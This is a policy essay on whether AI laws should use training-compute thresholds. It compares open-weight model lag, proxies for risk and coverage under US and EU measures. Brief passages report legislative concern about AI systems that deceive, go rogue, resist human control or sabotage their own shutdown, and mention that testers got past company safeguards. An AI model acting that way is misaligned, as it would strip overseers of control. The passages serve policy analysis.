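These models also pose a different kind of danger. A sequence model doesn't explain a protocol or correct a beginner's mistakes, and its output is of little use to anyone who can't make and test what it generates. It is therefore much more relevant to the claim that AI helps experts do something new than to the claim that it helps lone amateurs. That may change as general-purpose agents learn to operate such tools for people who couldn't do so themselves, the combination the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

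### How far open-weight models trail

The quickest route for anyone who can't pay for training is to wait for someone else to publish a good enough model. Several groups have measured how long this takes.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model with earlier closed models on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its own estimates, which also cover general capability.

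| Date of estimate | What it covers | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch AI) | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates show no clear trend. UK AISI thought the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from the six to ten months it had been through most of 2025, while Epoch's estimates of the gap in general capability rose slightly. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* offers a reason to expect no steady trend: a leading laboratory finds something new and jumps ahead, the others work out how it did it, and the gap closes until the next jump.

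An average lag in months can also hide a large gap on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking that the two governments had tested, but in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome. The strongest American models did so in about 20 of the 41. By October, Epoch reported, the newer GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that open-weight models had closed the gap in three months, but it suggests that the gap soon narrowed.

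The lag also depends on what a few companies choose to publish. Alibaba has recently leaned towards keeping models closed, and Meta has changed its mind more than once. If the leading Chinese developers all stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow quickly whatever happened to the cost of training.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders of a threshold can accept nearly all of this and reply that the most capable models come first from very large runs, while copies that need less computing come later. Epoch AI supports them, noting that the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and the reasoning model all came from OpenAI or Google, and that better methods probably can't make up for a tenth of the computing power. If new dangers appear first in a handful of expensive projects, a rule that covers those projects gives everyone else some warning.

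The reply is right about large runs in general but less convincing about any particular threshold. GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 a month later with perhaps an eighth of the computing power. If the estimate for GPT-5 is correct, one of the best models in the world was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes it as the time between the first demonstration of a capability, usually at great expense, and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Society can use that time to prepare. She thinks trying to stop AI's spread is the wrong approach to misuse and would put the effort into preparing instead.

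The buffer could last years against someone who trains a model from scratch. The best estimate is that the number of GPUs needed falls tenfold a year, so a training run that needs 20,000 GPUs would need 20 after three years. At threefold a year, the same drop would take more than six years. Against someone content to download a model, the buffer is more like four to seven months. The shorter period is the one that counts, so a threshold provides years of delay only if it also keeps the weights of dangerous models from being published or stolen.

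How people can use those months depends on the danger. Hacking is partly a contest, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. A model that can break into today's software will be much less useful once that software is fixed. Months of warning are therefore valuable against hacking, though not to everyone. One critic of open release said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

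If a model could take a novice through making a pandemic virus, it would be just as dangerous in 2030, when it would be obsolete and run on a cheap computer. The leading laboratories would have far better models by then, but the human immune system can't be patched like software. In this case, the buffer only provides time to build defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and speeding up vaccines. These would work against old and new models alike, but most take years to put in place, so a few months would help only if the work had started long before.

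In May 2025, Anthropic said for the first time that it could not rule out one of its models, Claude Opus 4, giving serious help with biological weapons. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025), who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked what would happen when a freely downloadable model caught up. He expected others to match Opus 4 within months. On Epoch's index it took about two months. Qwen3-235B, a freely downloadable model released that July, scored slightly higher than Opus 4, though within the margin of error. The index measures general capability rather than skill with viruses, so nobody can say that a dangerous threshold was crossed that summer. But if Opus 4 had been as dangerous as Anthropic feared, the world would have had roughly two months to prepare for a downloadable equivalent.

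Since June 2026, Anthropic has treated its strongest models as able to help people with basic training make a known weapon. If downloadable models lag by four to seven months in biology, as they do in hacking, an equivalent would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. None of these measurements shows that the lag is the same in biology.

Barnett concludes that delaying a model this dangerous is not enough. Nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone, and policing its use would mean watching even small clusters of chips, so governments should prevent such a model from being trained at all. But a fixed threshold can't do that for long. As training methods improve, the regulator has to keep lowering the threshold and also restrict research into better methods. If the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to 10^23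 within three years to keep covering that capability. The rule would then apply to training runs that cost about $140,000, and premise 4, that the rule spares everyone but the largest developers, would no longer be true.

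## Why laws use training compute to decide who is covered

Lawmakers want to know whether a model will help someone build a weapon, but they can't test a model before it is trained. They use training compute instead, even though a threshold may have to fall a thousandfold in three years to keep covering one capability. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen it. A law that applies earlier needs a measurable proxy for danger. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that computing power or its cost is a good enough proxy.

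### How closely compute tracks danger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) links training compute to risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures its prediction error. Lower loss usually brings greater capability, which usually brings greater risk.

The evidence is strongest for the link between compute and loss, where researchers have found regular mathematical relationships called scaling laws. The link between loss and capability is looser. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), an article from the Institute for Law and AI, early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability then appeared quite suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how good the defences are.

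A proxy can look sound at every step and still be rough overall, because the weaknesses of each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that compute and risk are linked by a simple chain of three steps, each with a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

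### The case for compute

Compute has practical advantages that make up for this. A developer can estimate compute before training from the planned model size and amount of data. The developer has to reserve chips in advance anyway, so it knows early whether a law will apply and can secure its servers before the run starts.

Outsiders can check a developer's training compute figure, at least in principle. Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, and a regulator could compare those records with the developer's report without seeing the model's design or data. But the law has to give the regulator access. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most well-known commercial models come without published compute figures. Outside estimates can be too rough to show which side of a threshold a model falls on, as with Claude Opus 4.

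Letting developers decide whether a law covers them is risky too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites an earlier New York AI rule that let companies judge for themselves whether it applied to them, and reports that few visibly complied.

A high threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. A company that can spend $70 million on one run can afford to test the resulting model. A compute threshold is hard to evade because training with less compute usually produces a worse model. If the law relied on a known test of dangerous skills instead, a developer could train a model to do badly on it. Developers could still get around a compute threshold in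 some ways, such as training several models just under it and combining their outputs.

People disagree about which computing to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the main run. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and the most they had seen was 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. The EU AI Act counts all the computing used to improve a model before release, including the computing used to generate training data. The EU's method suits current training practices better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of a measure that has become a poor proxy, because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that follows the main run. They also rely more on computing at the time of use, which neither method counts.

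### A filter or a verdict

Lawmakers can use a compute threshold to select models for closer examination, then decide what to do based on the results. Alternatively, they can treat every model above the threshold as dangerous and restrict it for that reason alone.

The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a contaminant's concentration as a filter and does a full risk assessment only if the concentration exceeds a set level. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds should serve only as this kind of filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute can trigger scrutiny and some precautions but should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The EU AI Act comes close to this approach. It presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a systemic risk, but the developer can present evidence that it doesn't.

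Proposals for international agreements are more likely than laws to use compute to decide whether a training run is allowed at all. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which would ban any run above a set amount of training compute. Their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A thousandfold disagreement is too large for a threshold that bans training runs, though it would be tolerable for one that only decided who gets tested.

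The distinction also answers part of a well-known criticism. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that this overlooks how laws use them. Their reply is a good defence of compute as a filter for the models it catches, but it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody is obliged to test.

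Restricting training itself raises a further difficulty because there is no model to test before a run. A regulator who refuses permission because the run is large is judging its safety by compute alone. Belfield suggests that developers could instead submit a structured argument that the run will be acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, with evidence about the capabilities they expect. The compute threshold would then decide only who has to submit one. But developers would have to forecast those capabilities, and the ones that appear suddenly are the hardest to predict.

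Security measures also need to be in place before test results are available. Heim and Koessler therefore propose that developers above the threshold protect their models' weights from the start, and be allowed to relax those protections if the model turns out to be harmless.

### The two errors

A law that uses a training compute threshold can cover a harmless model (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). Compute doesn't track danger perfectly, so no threshold avoids both errors. Raising the threshold exempts more harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

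The table below applies three thresholds to models from earlier sections. The April 2025 counts for 10^26 and 10^25 come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), and the 2024 count for 10^23 comes from Pistillo and colleagues.

| Threshold | Known models above it | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Evo 2 (DNA model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 | missed | missed | missed |
| 10^25 | about 30 | covered | missed | missed |
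| 10^23 | more than 200 | covered | covered | covered |

Suppose a model as capable as GPT-5 could help someone make a weapon. If the speculative estimate of its training compute is right, a threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover GPT-5. A threshold of 10^25 would cover GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, which scores almost as high. A threshold of 10^23 would cover both, along with many models that there is no reason to fear.

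Some dangerous models use too little training compute for any workable general threshold to cover them. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool that researchers changed to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated tens of thousands of molecules, including known biochemical agents and new molecules predicted to be at least as deadly. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, but it applied only to those trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A general model trained with just under 10^26 operations could have learned from every known protein sequence without meeting either threshold.

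Which error is worse depends on what the law makes a covered developer do. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would cause, r the chance that the legal duty prevents that harm, and c the cost of the duty. Covering the model is worthwhile if

p × r × H > c.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in harm. Testing that costs $1 million per model and prevents the harm half the time is worthwhile if at least one model in 5,000 is dangerous. A ban that always prevents the harm but gives up $1 billion in benefits per model is worthwhile only if at least one in ten is dangerous. This is why Heim and Koessler say that the stricter the requirements, the higher the compute threshold should be.

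Too many false positives can also lead to false negatives, because an agency with enough staff to examine 20 models properly can't do the same for 200. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that private auditors might respond to a surge in demand by doing poor work quickly.

### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^26 operations more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more people afford to train such a model but doesn't make it more dangerous. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $36 million in 2026 and $2.6 million in 2034. A rule written for the largest companies would then apply to ordinary start-ups, which is a reason to raise the threshold rather than lower it.

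Kumar and Manning forecast how many models fixed thresholds will cover. They projected the growth of the world's AI computing, divided it among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 operations, with a 90 percent interval of 45 to 148, and 165 models above 10^25, with an interval of 103 to 306.

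A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steady. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning expect it to apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But the law would stop covering some models that are as dangerous as those it covers now. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a run at today's frontier would fall below the threshold in about 17 months, and a newcomer could then train an equally dangerous model without oversight. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run. The largest known run is Grok 4, which would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but that figure would be too low if someone has done a larger run without disclosing it.

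Lawmakers can also let an agency change the threshold. Biden's order gave this job to the Secretary of Commerce, and the EU AI Act gives it to the European Commission. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators reconsider the threshold at least every couple of months. Pistillo and colleagues advise Congress to set a definite interval for reviews, because federal agencies are then more likely to carry them out. They add that Congress could let an agency publish a new threshold before taking public comments. Congress would need to grant such powers clearly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

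A law could also index the threshold to algorithmic progress, so that it falls as training becomes more efficient. The law might specify 10^25 operations at 2023 levels of efficiency, a measure known as effective compute. But there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. Plausible rates of progress range from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so two years of indexing could divide the threshold by anywhere from 4 to 2,500.

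### Other ways to decide who is covered

Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging any metric by when it becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table below applies versions of those tests to the main alternatives and lists each alternative's biggest weakness as a guard against engineered weapons.

| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Biggest weakness |
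|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, with access to data-center records | Misses efficient and specialised models |
| Cost of training | Roughly | Partly, from accounts | Depends on prices and bookkeeping |
| Company revenue | Yes | Easily, from audited accounts | Misses rich developers with no sales |
| Research spending | Roughly | Partly, if accounts separate out AI | Says little about any one model |
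| Measured capability | No | Only with access to the model | Tests can miss an ability |
| Number of users | No | Partly | Misses a model kept secret |

As hardware gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a fixed cost threshold therefore keeps exempting small developers without being amended, but it also exempts more capable models every year.

Revenue is a sensible measure for sparing companies that can't afford to comply, but it could miss a malicious developer, since a secret state programme or a billionaire's new start-up may sell nothing. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general tests of company size. DeepSeek was small but influential, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have fairly few employees for their importance, while such a test could cover a huge firm in another industry that is only trying out AI. A test based on research spending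 would catch a start-up with no sales and include the experiments that use more computing than the final run, but it can't distinguish spending on one dangerous project from spending on ten harmless ones.

Measured capability is much closer than training compute to what lawmakers care about. But small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, test questions leak into training data, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Pistillo and colleagues add that testing for weapons-related capabilities requires rare expertise and sensitive information.

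Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance rather than training compute, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. By that definition, Kimi K2.5 was a frontier model when it came out five months after GPT-5, although its training compute was below both the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds. The definition would leave out a specialised biological model that performs badly outside biology. Brundage and colleagues accept this and suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover such models.

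The number of users is a better guide to harms from widespread use, such as bias in hiring, than to harms from weapons. Developers of open-weight models may not know how many users their models have.

When lawmakers combine measures, the effect depends on whether a developer has to exceed all of them or just one. SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Requiring both reduces false positives but adds false negatives. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold based on its capabilities or reach. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for open-weight models, at least for some duties, because nobody can recall them.

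### Where the recommendations differ

Pistillo and colleagues favour compute most. They call it "an excellent initial threshold" and want capability tests to follow, along with a way to update the number. Bommasani and colleagues are more reluctant, saying that lawmakers should not use compute alone and that, if they use it at all, it may work best as a first filter. They would start from the purpose of the law. For misuse, that points towards tests of dangerous capabilities, though they admit that nobody has settled which tests to trust. Some people who commented on their draft defended compute thresholds, while others wanted a firmer rejection. Brundage and colleagues prefer measured performance, but they don't think the choice makes much difference to how audits should work. They and the California group want laws to allow for replacing the measure as well as changing the number.

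Some of this disagreement comes from timing, since Pistillo and colleagues wrote before reinforcement learning and the computing done when a model is used had become as important as they are now. More of it comes from the different jobs the authors have in mind. An auditor examining a company that already has a model can wait for test results, but a legislator who wants to act before training can't. Of these measures, only compute and cost are both available in advance and specific to the run. A regulator can therefore use compute to decide which large runs to look at first. Premise 4 also requires that developers below the threshold be safe to ignore, which compute can't establish.

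## Which developers the laws and bills of 2023 to 2026 reach

Most of the laws and bills written since 2023 start with a compute threshold, then add a test of revenue, spending or sales to decide which developers have serious duties. A test of revenue or sales could miss a group that wanted a model for making a weapon, because the group would have no reason to sell it.

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 cover very different sets of developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), sponsored by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it adds duties for the richer ones. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), sponsored by Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), covers only companies that offer an expensive AI system to other people and earn at least $500 million a year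 from it.

| Law or bill | Developers it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Companies training, or planning to train, a model above 10^26 operations (10^23 if the data are mainly biological sequences) | Tell the Commerce Department about training plans, security and safety tests | Repealed in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Above 10^25: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | In force; duties for new models began in August 2025 |
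| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Developers of a model that takes more than 10^26 operations and costs more than $100 million to train | Have a safety plan, security and a means of shutdown before training; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | All: publish a report at release, report serious incidents. Large: publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
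| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | After amendment, nearly the same as SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Developers of the largest models | Transparency and accountability measures | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Developers above 10^26 operations | Publish a report at release, report serious incidents, obey emergency orders | Introduced in July 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
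| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year | As above |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also pay a licensed outside body to judge whether the safety measures are adequate | As above |
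| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that offer others a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Be able to shut the system down, report incidents within 15 days, obey shutdown orders | Introduced in July 2026 |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York statutes. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes SB 315 as aimed at the largest models. A Utah bill, HB 286, also combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill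 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in 2024, had no threshold for identifying large developers because its duties fell on government agencies. It would have extended the government's tracking of software flaws to AI systems and set up a security centre at the National Security Agency.

### How the FRONTIER Act sorts developers

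The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal attempt so far, and its definition of danger is close to the idea of uplift. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving help that is "not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, so an alarming answer from a chatbot wouldn't be enough by itself.

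A developer in the lowest tier has two main duties. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any risk assessments. It must also tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Such incidents include theft of the model's weights, loss of control over the model and certain kinds of deception by it. Each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million a day, whatever its revenue.

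Large developers must also write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover how they test for catastrophic capabilities, how they protect the weights, and how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Every year an outside auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework. Every three months the developer sends the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, unless the department agrees to another schedule.

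For very large developers, the bill adds an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, this body judges whether the framework itself is adequate, which an annual audit of that kind can't determine. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The bill also lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to take algorithmic efficiency into account at least every two years, and better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. But if 10^26 turned out to be too high, Congress would have to pass another law to reduce it.

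The tiers were not in the sponsors' first draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Its main duties applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The FRONTIER Act lowered the revenue threshold for the main duties roughly thirtyfold, to $50 million over three years (an average of about $17 million a year), and added the test of AI spending.

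Trahan has since started to change the bill again. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The changes she summarised on 19 November would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she has not published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the changes would also add wider incident reporting and new audits for companies whose AI systems help build the next models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

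Neither House bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

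### Four imagined developers

Suppose four developers, each a plain version of someone the earlier sections discussed.

- **The secret group** trains a model on 20,000 H100s for nine months, has no revenue and offers the model to no one. By the earlier estimates, it uses about 1.9 × 10^26 operations and pays $260 million to $390 million in rent.
- **The large firm** sells a frontier model around the world, has strong safeguards, and earns and spends tens of billions of dollars.
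- **The small firm** downloads an open-weight model and trains it a little further, using about 8 × 10^20 operations.
- **The foreign laboratory** is outside both the United States and the EU, and publishes its weights for anyone to download.

| Law or bill | Secret group | Large firm | Small firm | Foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes, during training | Yes | No | Doubtful |
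| EU AI Act | No, unless it offers the model in the EU | Yes | No | Stricter duties only above 10^25 |
| SB 1047 | Yes, before training | Yes | No | Only above 10^26 and $100 million |
| SB 53 | In name, with almost no duties | Yes | No | Only above 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, in the lowest tier | Yes, in the top tier | Probably not | Only above 10^26 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Yes, if the system earns $500 million | No | No, if it only publishes weights |

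Supporters of restricting training worry most about the secret group. Executive Order 14110 would have covered it, because the order's reporting rule for models depended on the number of operations used in training, regardless of the developer's revenue. The group would have had to tell the government what it was training and how it was protecting the weights. The order also had a separate reporting rule for large clusters, set at 10^20 operations a second. Twenty thousand H100s have about a fifth of that capacity, so only the rule on models would have applied.

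SB 1047 would have gone further. Its tests of operations and cost both applied to the training run, and the group would have comfortably met both. The bill's first duties applied before training began. According to the legislative summary on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site, it would also have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. That duty is valuable against a secretive developer because it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

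Trump repealed the order, and Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought a law about large, expensive models could give people false confidence while smaller ones became just as dangerous. No U.S. law now in force requires the secret group to tell anyone that it has started a training run.

California's SB 53 does formally cover the group. The law counts anyone who has begun to train a frontier model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations as a frontier developer, so the group would become one on the first day of training. But a developer has to publish a report only when it makes a model available to others, which this group never does. The group would still have to report a serious incident, but the fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It also couldn't lawfully silence employees responsible for safety who wanted to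 warn the authorities, though I suspect few groups of this kind would have such employees.

 SB 53 itself therefore sets no fine for a developer in the group's position that ignores it.

The FRONTIER Act would fix that last weakness, since its fines apply at every tier, but it may not cover the secret group at all. Under its definitions, a frontier model must be a foundation model, and a foundation model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The group doesn't make its model available to anyone, so coverage depends on whether running it on rented chips counts as using it in commerce. A court could decide either way. The sponsors clearly meant to reach internal use, because the bill's emergency powers mention it by name. Deleting the phrase would settle the matter, and the bill would still have a link to commerce in its definition of a frontier developer.

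Even on the broader reading, the group would have few duties. Developers in the lowest tier don't have to announce a training run, write a safety plan or add safeguards. The group would have to report to the Commerce Department if someone stole its weights, or within 72 hours of an attack that its model had helped to cause. People who had built a model to make a weapon would be very unlikely to file such a report. A more promising provision lets members of the public report incidents confidentially. A worried employee at the cloud company could use it, but the report would fit the definition of an incident only if theft, harm or loss of control had already occurred.

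The AI Kill Switch Act does not cover the group, because the group has no outside users and earns nothing from the system. Either reason alone would exclude it. The EU AI Act's duties generally would not apply to the group's model either if it stays secret, because they cover models that a provider places on the European market. This is so even though the Act has no revenue test and the group would pass its threshold of 10^25 operations after about two weeks.

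The group could also stop early, after four and a half months, when it would have used about 9.5 × 10^25 operations. That is just below the 10^26 threshold in the American measures based on operation counts.

Every measure with a clear numerical test applies to the large firm, and the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would fall on it. Covering the firm makes sense even though it already has strong safeguards, because its weights are the most worth stealing and GAO's testers got past the safeguards of four companies much like it.

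None of the measures places frontier duties on the small firm, even if it removes every safeguard from the model it downloaded. The EU's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, a third would be about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, more than two thousand times what the small firm uses. The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, and it doesn't plainly say that one company must have done both. If someone published the weights of a model trained above 10^26, the Act, read strictly, could treat everyone who fine-tuned it as a frontier developer, including people who strip out safeguards and thousands of harmless hobbyists.

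Whether these measures cover the foreign laboratory depends mostly on how efficiently it trains. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the American threshold and a little over half of the European one. A laboratory that publishes a model like that has no frontier duties under any of the American measures, though the European Commission could still designate the model as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities. If the laboratory trained above 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act's wording would cover it, because publishing weights that Americans can copy counts as deployment. However, collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult.

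### Why sponsors want a revenue test

Sponsors have indicated that they want to spare small companies and academic researchers. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on a handful of companies and leaves alone "the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider the burden on small businesses when updating its definitions, and it exempts systems that people operate or offer only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 exempted universities doing academic research.

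Cost is a good reason to reserve some duties for rich companies. Licensed verifiers with access to everything would be expensive, and there may not be many of them. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, warns that a shortage of assessors could have the same effect as a ban, although it accepts that a small laboratory would not face one on its first day. Requiring verification of every developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would make the shortage worse.

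The reason is much weaker for cheap duties such as notifying the government of a training run. A threshold of 10^26 operations already exempts universities and ordinary start-ups, which can't afford a run that size. A revenue test exempts few others except developers with a great deal of money and few or no sales, such as the secret group. So the test adds little protection for the people its sponsors talk about, and it exempts the kind of developer that originally worried Congress. As computing gets cheaper, though, a revenue test would begin to exempt some of the start-ups that Franklin had in mind.

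Some developers without revenue are entirely legitimate. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, said at the outset that it would sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong essay on the FRONTIER Act, puts its value at $32 billion and the length of its website at about 320 words. The essay welcomes the bill's public register because people would finally see who is working at the frontier. But the register starts at the large tier. A company like this could spend several billion dollars on a frontier model and stay off it, provided that its revenue over three years didn't exceed $50 million. (The bill doesn't say whether interest on the investors' money counts as revenue, which for a company with billions in the bank could decide the matter.)

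A test based only on spending would do better, though a threshold of $1 billion is high for this purpose. If the secret group spent as much on experiments as on its final run, and paid staff in the proportions Epoch AI found for earlier models, it would spend between $700 million and $1.5 billion in total, so it might fall on either side of the threshold. A group that copied published methods and skipped most of the experiments would stay well below it.

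New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, so it would have covered the secret group. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this spending test with a revenue test of $500 million, close to California's rule. The change simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states, but it also exempted the secret group from the main duties.

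A revenue test makes more sense for the AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors are worried about losing control of AI systems. In a statement from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu described systems that "go rogue" or resist human control while carrying out financial transactions or running transport. The more people use such a system, the more damage it can do, and revenue is a reasonable sign of wide use. The bill's list of incidents fits that concern, as it includes a system that sabotages its own shutdown and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people. A system that followed a user's instructions to help design a weapon would probably not be a covered incident.

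### Which provisions restrict training

Most of these measures are about disclosure. Executive Order 14110 required only reports. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they write the framework themselves. The EU AI Act also requires developers to evaluate models trained with more than 10^25 operations and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to train them.

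Of these laws and bills, SB 1047 came closest to setting conditions on training. Before starting a run, a developer would have needed security measures, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut everything down. No official would have had to approve the run, so a developer could have started the day it met these conditions.

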